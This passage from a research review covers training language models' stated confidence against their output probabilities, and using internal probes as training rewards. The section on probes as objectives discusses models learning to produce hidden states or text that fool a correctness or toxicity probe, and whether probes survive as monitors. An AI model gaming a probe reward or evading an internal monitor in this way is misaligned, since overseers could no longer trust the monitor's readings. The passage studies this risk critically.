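The training target can also come from the model's output probabilities, which requires no graded answers. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues, 2025) did this with DPO on multiple-choice questions. In each pair, the rejected response is the model's own, and the preferred response is a copy that replaces the stated confidence with the probability of the answer letter.

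This makes stated confidence only as good as output confidence, which is often too high after preference training. For example, if the model states 70% confidence in a wrong answer but assigns that answer's letter a probability of 0.97, the preferred response is the one that gives 97%, so the training makes the stated confidence worse.

The method did not always align the two kinds of confidence. The table shows averages over four datasets, except for accuracy on TruthfulQA.

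| Model | Gap between stated and output confidence | Rank correlation | Accuracy, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.9 → 5.0 points | 0.34 → 0.42 | 59.7% → 60.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.0 → 48.9 points | 0.19 → 0.13 | 32.8% → 21.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.7 → 44.0 points | 0.28 → 0.23 | 29.7% → 37.8% |

Even Gemma's improvement may be partly an artefact, because both its stated and its output confidence were mostly above 90% before training, and the model could narrow the gap by stating high numbers more often. The other two models' results may be due to the DPO loss, which can fall even if a model moves most of its probability to a third number that is neither the old one nor the new one. SFT on the new number wouldn't allow this.

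Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues acknowledge that their method is most useful when output confidence is better calibrated than stated confidence. They don't report whether stated confidence became a better predictor of correctness.

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses a different output score as the target, based on the probability the model assigns to an answer being true. The method moves stated confidence towards this score in small steps with LoRA. The score comes from the model with the adapter switched off, so training doesn't change the target, and any errors already in it remain.

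### When the probe's score becomes the objective

In Probe-SD, the probe scores saved responses once, so training doesn't reward the model for hidden states that the probe would score higher. When training favours responses because of their probe scores, the model might learn to produce hidden states or text that score well without having the property the probe was fitted to detect.

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, tested this with a linear probe for correctness on Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained with RL on an arithmetic puzzle. The probe identified correct solutions almost perfectly, but when Yeung and Ramaswamy added it to the RL reward, the model's performance collapsed.

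Some results on other properties are more encouraging. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) trained Gemma 3 1B to reply less offensively to toxic comments. The model wrote five replies to each comment. Either a text classifier or probes on the model's hidden states picked the least and most toxic replies, and DPO trained the model to prefer the least toxic. Before training, 23% of replies were toxic.

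| Toxicity judged by | Toxic replies after DPO | AUROC, old probes not used in training | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Probes worked better after the training that had used probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO needs the features that separate preferred from rejected replies, and so preserves the features the probe reads. However, they ran each experiment only once. If the AUROCs come from the same 100 test comments as the toxicity rates, each depends on only 11 to 15 toxic replies. The refitted probes also did worse than the old ones after classifier-based DPO. With enough data, refitted probes should do at least as well, so there may have been too few toxic replies left to fit them properly.

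The difference may have another explanation. The text classifier used in training also supplied the labels for testing the probes. Training against it may have left mainly replies that it scored as borderline, which would be harder for any probe to separate.

With SFT, Wehner and Fritz added the probe's score to the loss as a penalty, so training could adjust the hidden states directly to lower it. The probe used in training then had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 after SFT without the penalty. Refitted probes reached 0.973, so most of the information was still readable. The penalty reduced toxic replies only from 38% to 35%.

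An informal forum report from 2026 describes using DPO to train Qwen3.6-27B to prefer responses that two probes rated as less hallucinated and better reasoned. After training, the original hallucination probe had an AUROC of about 0.50, while the AUROC of refitted probes had risen from 0.472 to 0.528 over 200 steps. The report concludes that the model had learned a new direction that the original probes could not detect.

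The numbers don't support this conclusion. The hallucination probe's AUROC on these test examples was already about 0.50 before training, so DPO can't have caused the failure. The refitted probes also stayed close to chance throughout. With 100 examples of each kind, the standard error of such an AUROC would be about 0.04, so a result of 0.528 is too weak to show that the model had learned anything these probes could detect. Testing every checkpoint on the same examples can also make a chance trend look smooth.

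One safeguard in RL is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) does this when it trains a model to write useful practice problems. The reward then depends only on the text of each problem, so the model can't raise it by changing its own hidden states. The model could still learn to write text that misleads the probe.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) also takes its reward from probes on the original model, using them to score how well a model corrects its own hallucinations. The trained model starts from the same weights, so the probes can be applied to it too. Goodfire, the interpretability company that developed the method, reports that hallucinations became less common and that the probe still worked as a monitor after training.
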